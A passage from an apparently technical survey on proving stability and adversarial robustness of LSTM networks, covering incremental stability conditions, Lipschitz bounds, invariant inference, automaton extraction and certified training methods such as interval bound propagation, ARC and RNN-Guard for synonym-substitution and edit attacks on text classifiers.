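Up to one run in a hundred may therefore leave the estimated range. The guarantee also ends at step 2,000 and applies only to signals drawn from the same distribution as the samples, so it does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker. The stability result has none of these limitations, but it does not show that the pH stays near the range found by sampling.

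De Carli and colleagues used measurements from a real oven that shrinks plastic film around packs of bottles. The model predicts 12 temperatures from seven inputs, including heater settings, fan speed and the presence of bottles. Of the twelve experiments, each lasting between 2 and 7.5 hours, they used nine for training, two for validation and one for testing. The stable LSTM had a slightly higher median fit than a stable GRU with about 11 times as many parameters. Both fitted the test data better than ordinarily trained networks, and a physics-based model with 74 parameters had the worst fit.

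This is evidence that stability need not reduce accuracy when the real process is stable, as an oven is. It is weaker evidence that stability improves accuracy, because there was only one test experiment and the ordinary networks reused layer sizes and learning rates that De Carli and colleagues had tuned for the stable ones.

### Comparing two runs

ISS bounds one run of the network at a time. It does not guarantee that two runs with the same inputs and different starting states converge, and it does not limit how far a small change to the inputs can move the output. Robustness requires incremental ISS, which bounds the distance between two runs a and b:

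```
‖s_t^a − s_t^b‖ ≤ β(‖s_0^a − s_0^b‖, t) + γ(largest ‖x_k^a − x_k^b‖)
```

Schimperna and Magni use an existing condition under which this holds for LSTMs. The distances between the two cell states and the two hidden states at one step are at most a fixed 2 × 2 matrix times those at the previous step, plus a term for the difference in the inputs. If the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1, the old distances die out. One of its entries is

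```
α = ¼·‖R_f‖₂·C + I·‖R_g‖₂ + ¼·‖R_i‖₂·G,   C = IG/(1 − F)
```

where R_f and R_i are the recurrent weights of the forget and input gates, and ¼ is the steepest slope of the sigmoid. The first term covers the effect of a changed forget gate on the stored value, which is why the invariant bound C appears in it. *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks* (2023) proves that a network with several layers is incrementally ISS if each layer meets the condition.

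If a network passes, changing every frame by at most ε changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of ε, regardless of sequence length. A classification is then safe at every step if its margin exceeds the possible change in scores. The pH and oven experiments do not test such certificates, and the worst-case multiple could be far too large to certify useful margins.

Tighter invariant sets make the condition easier to satisfy because they reduce C and the gate bounds. Yoshihara and colleagues generated 20 LSTMs with random weights and tightened the sets for 20 rounds, which lowered the spectral radius by 32% on average. All the networks then satisfied the condition. In the one-unit cell, tightening lowers the spectral radius from about 2.1 to 1.8, so the cell still fails the condition.

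Yoshihara and colleagues also bound the recovery time, the number of steps an LSTM's output takes to return to within a chosen distance of the undisturbed output after abnormal inputs end. Their bound uses only the weights, so it holds for disturbances that no dataset contains. In a test on a model of two connected water tanks, stricter stability requirements shortened the recovery time but increased the prediction error. The extra rounds of tightening improved the bound much less in this test than on the random networks.

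### The cost in long memory

An LSTM keeps information over many steps by holding its forget gate close to 1, while stability requires old information to fade. Miller and Hardt make the conflict precise for models whose update is a contraction, meaning that one step reduces the distance between any two states by at least a factor λ < 1. If a unit of input moves the state by at most L and no input exceeds B, a copy of the network that starts from zero and reads only the last k frames reaches almost the same state. The difference is at most ε once

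```
k ≥ log(L·B / ((1 − λ)·ε)) / log(1/λ)
```

For λ = 0.9, LB = 1 and ε = 0.01, this gives k = 66. Anything that happened more than 66 steps ago can change the state by at most 0.01.

A verifier could use the same inequality to cover sequences of every length by proving the property for all windows of 66 frames, with a margin large enough to absorb the remaining difference. But the MNIST radii had already shrunk at 14 frames, and a smaller λ would restrict the network further.

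*Do RNN and LSTM have Long Memory?* (2020) reaches a related conclusion through statistics. It gives conditions on the weights under which an LSTM driven by random noise has short memory, meaning that its dependence on the past decays exponentially. It concludes that the forget gate has the main influence.

Miller and Hardt measured the effect of their stability condition by training LSTMs with and without it. The condition is also strict. With F = 0.9, the absolute values of the recurrent weights into each forget gate must add up to less than 0.01.

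| Task | Measure | Unconstrained LSTM | Stable LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chorales by Bach | negative log-likelihood, lower is better | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labelling words in flight queries | F1 score, higher is better | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predicting words | perplexity, lower is better | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Predicting characters | bits per character, lower is better | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Enforcing stability reduced performance only a little on the first two tasks but a lot on language. Miller and Hardt argue that the language gap overstates the performance lost to stability itself. When they searched for the worst pairs of states on input sequences from the data, the unconstrained character model behaved as a contraction over blocks of about 80 steps, and the word model over about 100. The gap could then be due to the strictness of their sufficient condition and their not retuning the training settings for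 the stable networks. However, a search on typical data can't prove stability, and an attacker can choose inputs outside the data.

The objection matters less for models of physical processes. Schimperna and Magni acknowledge that a stable LSTM can only represent a stable plant, but they note that unstable plants are hard to identify from data anyway and suggest first stabilizing such a plant with an inner control loop. Their five-unit pH model satisfies the incremental condition and has a fit of 94.0%. The 98% fit of Bonassi and colleagues is on a less strict scale, which does not subtract the average pH. Yoshihara and colleagues, however, expect both the loss of accuracy and the looseness of their recovery bound to become significant problems on tasks that need long memory.

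### Lipschitz bounds

If a network has Lipschitz constant L, changing its input by a distance d changes its output by at most L·d. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, compute an upper bound on the smallest such L for plain recurrent networks. Their method, RNN-SDP, unrolls the network and assumes only that each tanh has a slope between 0 and 1. This turns the search for L into a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem over matrices that solvers handle efficiently.

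They trained 100 networks to predict the water levels in three connected tanks and compared the certified bound with the largest sensitivity a gradient search found. The bound was less than 1% higher for a single step and about 30% higher for long sequences. Sampling ten million random input pairs found much lower sensitivities than the gradient search, and the gap grew with sequence length. The bound also covers errors in the starting state, which matter for controllers that restart the model often.

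RNN-SDP does not cover LSTMs. It relies on activation functions of one variable with fixed slope limits, whereas the slope of the gate product σ(x)·y with respect to x can be as large as |y|/4. An extension would need a bound on the stored value, which the invariant set could supply. RNN-SDP also covers only a finite number of steps. Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested up to 100, and the bounds levelled off early, but only a separate stability condition guarantees that they stay level. For their networks, the condition is that the recurrent weight matrix has a spectral norm below 1.

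### Inferring an invariant

Formulas such as IG/(1 − F) fix the shape of the invariant set in advance. Jacoby and colleagues built a tool for plain ReLU networks that instead searches for an invariant and checks each candidate by induction. The starting state must satisfy the proposed bound, and one step from any state that satisfies the bound must lead to a state that also satisfies it. They report that the tool performs orders of magnitude better than the previous state of the art.

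The one-unit example shows that the same logic applies to an LSTM cell. Suppose the proposed set is |c| ≤ 3.2 and |h| ≤ 0.7. Inside it, the forget gate is at most σ(1.7) ≈ 0.846, and the new content is at most σ(0.85)·tanh(0.85) ≈ 0.484. The next memory is therefore at most 0.846·3.2 + 0.484 ≈ 3.19, and the next hidden value is at most 0.698. Both are within the set's limits, so a state that starts in the set stays there at every later step. The set |c| ≤ 3 with the same limit on h fails this check because the bound on the next memory is 3.02.

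Each check involves a single step, so errors do not build up along the sequence. The hard part is finding a good invariant to propose. Boxes ignore the links between memory entries, and a shape that captures them requires bounding the gate products over the whole set. A set can contain the memory at every step and still allow unsafe outputs, so the invariant must also exclude those.

### Automata from queries

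For LSTMs that read symbols from a finite alphabet, such as characters or the event types in a log, another approach is to extract a finite automaton. This is a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state as it reads symbols and accepts or rejects the sequence at the end. Standard algorithms can check properties of an automaton on sequences of every length.

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) builds an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the LSTM accepts a given string, and running the LSTM on that string gives the answer. The algorithm tests many beginnings of strings, each followed by the same set of endings, and treats beginnings that give the same answers for all endings as one state. An equivalence query then checks whether the resulting automaton agrees with the LSTM on every string. If it doesn't, the algorithm uses a string on which they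 differ to find where to separate states, then repeats the process.

An LSTM is trained to accept strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's. It accepts the empty string, "b" and "aa", and rejects "a" and "ab". An automaton with two states, one for an even count and one for an odd count, gives the same answers on these strings. Every property of this automaton is easy to prove, including that adding two a's to a string never changes whether it is accepted.

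But if the LSTM tracks the count correctly only up to 50 a's, the claim is false for the network even though the proof about the automaton is correct. The proof applies to the network only if the network and the automaton agree on all strings, and no finite number of membership queries can establish that. In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav applied L* to recurrent networks, including LSTMs. They answered equivalence queries by comparing the automaton with a finite partition of the network's state space. Disagreements led them to real counterexamples, but agreement did not prove equivalence.

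A proof could use induction in the same way as an invariant argument. The verifier would assign a region of cell and hidden states to each state of the automaton. It would then check that the LSTM starts in the right region, that each symbol moves every point of a region into the region of the automaton's next state, and that the LSTM and the automaton give the same verdict throughout each region. This takes finitely many one-step checks. However, if the LSTM stops counting correctly after 50 a's, no such regions exist for the two-state automaton.

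Random testing gives a weaker, statistical result. If the automaton and the LSTM disagree on a share ε of strings drawn from some distribution, the probability that they agree on all N independent samples is (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). Agreement on all of 13,816 samples therefore gives confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ that they disagree on at most 0.1% of strings from that distribution. Any property proved for the automaton then holds for the LSTM on at least 99.9% of those strings. If the algorithm tests several automata in turn, each test needs more samples to keep the same overall confidence.

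Checking the property directly on 13,816 sampled runs of the LSTM would support the same statement without an automaton. The automaton is more useful for finding faults, because an algorithm can search it for a string that violates the property, and one run of the LSTM on that string shows whether the violation is real. The statistical guarantee is weakest on long sequences. Samples of at most 20 symbols can't reveal the failure after 50 a's, however many of them agree.

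## Training LSTMs so that they can be verified

Stability conditions restrict an LSTM's weights so that a guarantee holds. Certified training also shapes the weights to make proofs possible, but it aims for robustness around the training inputs. At each training step, a verifier computes sound bounds on the network's scores over a set of altered inputs, and the loss penalizes the worst outcome those bounds allow. Minimizing this loss favours weights that give correct answers and tight bounds.

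Most certified training computes bounds with interval arithmetic, a method called interval bound propagation (IBP). *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed on image classifiers that these bounds can be loose for networks in general, but that a network trained with a suitable loss and schedule can adapt until they are tight.

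### The loss and the schedule

For an input X with correct class j, let m_i be the verifier's lower bound on the margin F_j − F_i over all permitted changes. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes interval training in terms of the same score differences. The loss is

```
ordinary loss     A = log(1 + Σ exp(F_i(X) − F_j(X)))
worst-case loss   B = log(1 + Σ exp(−m_i))
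total             (1 − κ)·A + κ·B
```

where the sums run over the rival classes i and κ lies between 0 and 1. B is at least as large as the ordinary loss at any permitted input. For example, suppose that there are two classes, that the margin on the original input is 2, and that its lower bound is −1. Then A ≈ 0.13 and B ≈ 1.31, and the total for κ = 0.8 is about 1.08. Training can reduce the total by raising the margin or by narrowing the gap of 3 between the margin and its bound. The bounds are formulas in the weights, so the usual gradient methods apply.

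Early in training, bounds over the full set of changes can be too wide to guide the weights, so the set usually starts small. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia and colleagues shrink each input interval [l, u] towards the original value x:

```
[x − τ·(x − l),  x + τ·(u − x)],   τ rising from 0 to 1
```

If x = 0.3 and the full interval is [0.1, 0.7], τ = 0.5 shrinks it to [0.2, 0.5]. For an L∞ perturbation, raising τ gradually amounts to raising ε gradually. Jia and colleagues also raised κ from 0 to 0.8 and tested each choice on an LSTM that classifies IMDB film reviews. The percentages are shares of 1,000 development reviews.

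| Size of the changes (τ) | Weight of the penalty (κ) | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| rising | rising | 62.5% |
| fixed at 1 | rising | 43.7% |
| rising | fixed at 0.8 | 63.0% |
| fixed at 1 | fixed at 0.8 | 62.0% |

For this LSTM, increasing τ gradually matters only if κ also starts low. This may be because a network trained with almost no penalty first reaches weights with very loose bounds, and a penalty on the full-size set then does not easily move it away from them.

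### How training tightens intervals

Interval bounds are loose on ordinary LSTMs because interval arithmetic adds up effects that cancel in the real network. Two networks can therefore compute the same function and have different bounds. For example, one network might compute a score as 3a − 2b, where a and b both equal the input x, while another outputs x directly. For x in [−0.1, 0.1], interval arithmetic gives [−0.5, 0.5] for the first and [−0.1, 0.1] for the second. Both have the same ordinary loss, but the worst-case loss computed from the intervals is lower for the second.

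Pushing gates towards fully open or fully closed during training is another plausible way to tighten the bounds on gate products, though its effect has not been measured. The interval rule for a product is exact when one factor is constant, and a gate is nearly constant when its pre-activation is far from zero. For example, the gate changes by 0.24 as its pre-activation goes from −0.5 to 0.5, but by only 0.01 as it goes from 4 to 5.

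*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) proves that interval training tightens the bounds of deep linear networks and finds the same effect in ReLU networks. Training methods that do not use intervals did not tighten the bounds. This helps explain why interval training has consistently outperformed training with more precise bounds, although the study does not cover LSTMs.

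### Synonym substitution

Jia and colleagues let an attacker replace every word in a review with any of up to eight similar words, subject to a check that the result is plausible English. The median IMDB review then has 10^31 variants, too many to check one by one. To cover them all, the verifier encloses the vectors of each word and its substitutes in the smallest possible box and propagates the boxes through the LSTM.

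Such a box also contains points that correspond to no word, so it should fit the substitutes closely. Jia and colleagues added a trainable layer that transforms the word vectors before the verifier draws the boxes, so training can move substitutes to positions that a box fits tightly. Without this arrangement, their convolutional network reached at most 52.2% certified accuracy on the development reviews, compared with 72.5% with it.

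Their LSTM reads each review in both directions and averages its hidden states before classifying. The results below are shares of 1,000 test reviews. The attack uses a genetic algorithm to search for harmful combinations of substitutes. Data augmentation adds randomly altered reviews to the training set.

| Training | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Data augmentation | 33.0% | 0.0% |
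| Interval training | 64.7% | 63.0% |

After interval training, the true share of robust reviews lies between 63.0% and 64.7%, so intervals leave at most 1.7 percentage points unverified. That gap is small for reviews that can be hundreds of words long. However, IMDB has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so a network that always gives the same answer is robust on about half of them. The worst-case loss can favour such a network, because a constant answer makes every margin bound exact.

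Each epoch of certified training took two to four times as long as an ordinary one. The accuracy of Jia and colleagues' convolutional network on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%, but they do not report the LSTM's accuracy on these reviews.

They also tested whether a certified LSTM can retain information. The network had to classify whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while an attacker could replace every word in between with any other. It reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 sequences, but these had at most ten words. Training succeeded only after 50 epochs without the certified loss.

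### Grouping sentences by the edits they have used

Boxes around synonyms let every word change at once. They can't express a limit of two changes per sentence, or edits that add or remove words. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) introduced a small language for describing such attacks. Each edit specifies which words it matches, what can replace them, and how many times it can be used. For example, an edit could delete "to" or "the" at most twice. Edits may not overlap.

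Their later paper, *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (2021), presents ARC, a method for verifying and training LSTMs against these edits. ARC groups partly edited sentences by how many original words they cover and how many times they have used each edit. Let G(j, k) be a box that contains the cell and hidden states after j original words and exactly k substitutions. It is the smallest box that contains both

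```
LSTM(x_j, G(j−1, k))                     word j stays
LSTM(substitutes for x_j, G(j−1, k−1))   word j changes
```

If a sentence has four words, each word has eight substitutes, and at most two words may be replaced, the groups contain the following numbers of word sequences.

| Original words read | No changes | One change | Two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | – |
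| 2 | 1 | 16 | 64 |
| 3 | 1 | 24 | 192 |
| 4 | 1 | 32 | 384 |

The 24 sequences with one change after three words are the 16 from the row above with the third word unchanged, plus 8 in which only the third word changes. ARC represents all 24 with a single box. The last row adds up to 417 sentences, but the whole table has only 12 groups, which ARC computes with 16 interval evaluations of the cell. Running the LSTM on each sentence separately would take 1,668 steps. For a sentence of 20 words, there are 12,321 sentences but only 60 groups.

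The same scheme handles edits that change the sentence's length, because the edits used so far determine how many words the LSTM has read. If the attacker may also duplicate one unchanged word, the four-word sentence has 1,285 variants in 21 groups. The number of groups is proportional to the sentence length times the number of possible combinations of edit counts.

ARC loses precision when it merges states. If one edit leads to states in [1, 2] and another to states in [10, 12], the merged interval is [1, 12], most of which neither edit can reach. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) had already applied this recursion to substitutions alone, but it ended its training with plain intervals, which let every word change.

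### Certified and true robustness

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni trained LSTMs on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and allowed up to two uses of each edit. The sentences are short enough to try every variant, so the exact share of robust sentences is known. All figures are shares of the test set.

| Edits allowed | Training | Correct without edits | Certified by ARC | Truly robust |
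|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete stop words, substitute synonyms | ordinary | 84.6% | 4.6% | 68.9% |
| | ARC | 82.5% | 72.5% | 77.0% |
| Duplicate words, substitute synonyms | ordinary | 84.6% | 0.5% | 55.1% |
| | ARC | 80.2% | 55.4% | 64.0% |
| Delete stop words, duplicate words | ordinary | 84.6% | 1.2% | 65.2% |
| | ARC | 82.6% | 69.4% | 74.6% |

In the first setting, the ordinary LSTM is robust on 68.9% of the sentences, but interval analysis proves this for only 4.6%. Training with ARC raises true robustness by 8 points and certified accuracy by 68, so most of the gain in certified accuracy comes from tighter bounds. Data augmentation raises true robustness to 74.4%, nearly as high as with ARC, but certified accuracy is only 5.5%.

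ARC training lowers ordinary accuracy by 2 to 4.4 points. The guarantees also weaken as the attacker is allowed more edits. For the LSTM trained against two duplications and two substitutions, certified accuracy fell from 63.7% when the attacker could make one of each to 41.7% when it could make five of each. With five of each, a sentence can have about 10^10 variants, yet checking the whole test set took only a few minutes.

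### RNN-Guard and attacks on every frame

RNN-Guard defends against small numerical changes to all the word vectors of a review. It uses the same kind of loss, but computes bounds with InterZono, the intersection of two zonotopes, instead of plain intervals. Zhang and colleagues compared it with ordinary training, training on examples from two gradient attacks (FGSM and PGD), and certified training with POPQORN and Cert-RNN. They report gains in certified accuracy over the other methods of 15.47 percentage points (for a plain recurrent network) to 67.65 points (for a GRU). For LSTMs, with changes of up to 0.03 per coordinate, the gain over the best alternative ranges from 36.81 to 67.26 points.

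| Reviews and hidden units | Certified, best alternative | Certified, RNN-Guard | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, RNN-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes, 32 | 1.00% | 65.29% | 75.24% | 73.94% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, 64 | 1.95% | 63.85% | 75.28% | 73.94% |
| Yelp, 32 | 29.58% | 66.39% | 79.83% | 72.39% |
| Yelp, 64 | 0.42% | 67.68% | 80.00% | 73.16% |

Accuracy on unaltered reviews falls by about 1.3 points on Rotten Tomatoes and about 7 on Yelp. A training epoch takes 58 minutes instead of 9 seconds for the smaller LSTM on Rotten Tomatoes, and almost 13 hours on Yelp.

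The comparison favours RNN-Guard because RNN-Guard's own verifier computes all the certified accuracies, and because the versions of POPQORN and Cert-RNN it includes train networks only against changes to a single frame. The comparison also omits plain interval training, the most obvious competitor. On Yelp, the 64-unit LSTM trained with PGD withstood a PGD attack on 72.47% of reviews, compared with 69.99% for RNN-Guard, but the verifier could certify the PGD-trained network on only 0.42% of reviews.

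A more serious problem is that some of the published results contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, which searches for the combination of techniques that works best against each defence. Under this attack, the 32-unit LSTM trained with RNN-Guard classified 56.80% of Rotten Tomatoes reviews correctly, which is below its certified accuracy of 65.29%. If a certificate is sound, no attack within its limits can change the certified prediction, so either the attack used different limits or inputs, or some certificates are false. The unsound formula printed for Cert-RNN's gate products can't be the whole explanation, because plain recurrent networks, which have no gates, show the same contradiction. Until someone explains the contradiction, the certified accuracies in the table are not reliable guarantees.

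### Cert-RNN's comparison of defences

Du and colleagues used Cert-RNN to measure how much FGSM, PGD and interval training each enlarge the certified radius around a single frame. The only LSTM in this test classifies MNIST digits. Its accuracy was 98% with each of the three methods and 96% with ordinary training, and interval training gave the largest certified radii.

They give exact figures only for plain recurrent networks. On a dataset of toxic comments, the average radius was 0.0205 with ordinary training, 0.0258 with FGSM, 0.0238 with PGD and 0.0416 with interval training. A separate table lists 0.0332 for ordinary training and 0.0428 for interval training on the same task, which would make the improvement from interval training 29% rather than 103%.

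Du and colleagues also trained plain networks with Cert-RNN's bounds. On each of three text datasets, the radii were only 2% to 4% larger than with interval training, and ordinary accuracy was one point lower. These results give little reason to use more precise bounds during training, but this may not hold for LSTMs, where gate products make intervals much looser.

### Replacing the model in use

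Certified training replaces the model instead of verifying the one in use. It therefore doesn't help an organization that can't replace its LSTM, because a certificate for the new weights implies nothing about the old ones. For an ordinarily trained LSTM, ARC certified only 5% of the first 100 SST2 sentences with up to three substitutions. POPQORN certified 28%, even though it had to cover a larger set of changes, but it took 12.7 minutes per sentence, compared with 0.17 seconds for ARC.

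The objection is much weaker if the organization can deploy the new network. The bounds are sound for any weights, so training against them does not make the proof circular. The ARC-trained LSTMs were also actually more robust than the ordinary ones, by 8 to 9 points in the three settings above.

The network that is easiest to certify isn't always the most robust. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni compared three methods on IMDB with up to two substitutions. ASCC trains against harmful mixtures of synonym vectors but computes no sound bounds.

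| Training | Correct without edits | Certified by ARC | Truly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, any number of substitutions | 76.8% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| ASCC | 82.8% | 0.0% | 80.8% |
| ARC | 86.3% | 71.0% | 78.2% |

Choosing by certified accuracy would reject ASCC, which is the most robust of the three against this attack. ARC's network has higher ordinary accuracy and offers proofs for individual reviews, so the better choice depends on whether the user needs those proofs. The first row also shows the drawback of defending against an unlimited number of substitutions when the attacker can make only two.

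*SAFER* (2020) avoids bounding the gates. It runs the model on many randomly altered copies of a text and derives a statistical guarantee for the combined prediction. On an LSTM trained with data augmentation, it certified 89.7% of IMDB reviews against up to two substitutions, while ARC certified 0.1%. The guarantee has a 1% significance level and applies to the combined prediction, not to a single run of the LSTM. SAFER leaves the weights unchanged, but the system in use has to output the combined prediction, which requires thousands of runs each time.
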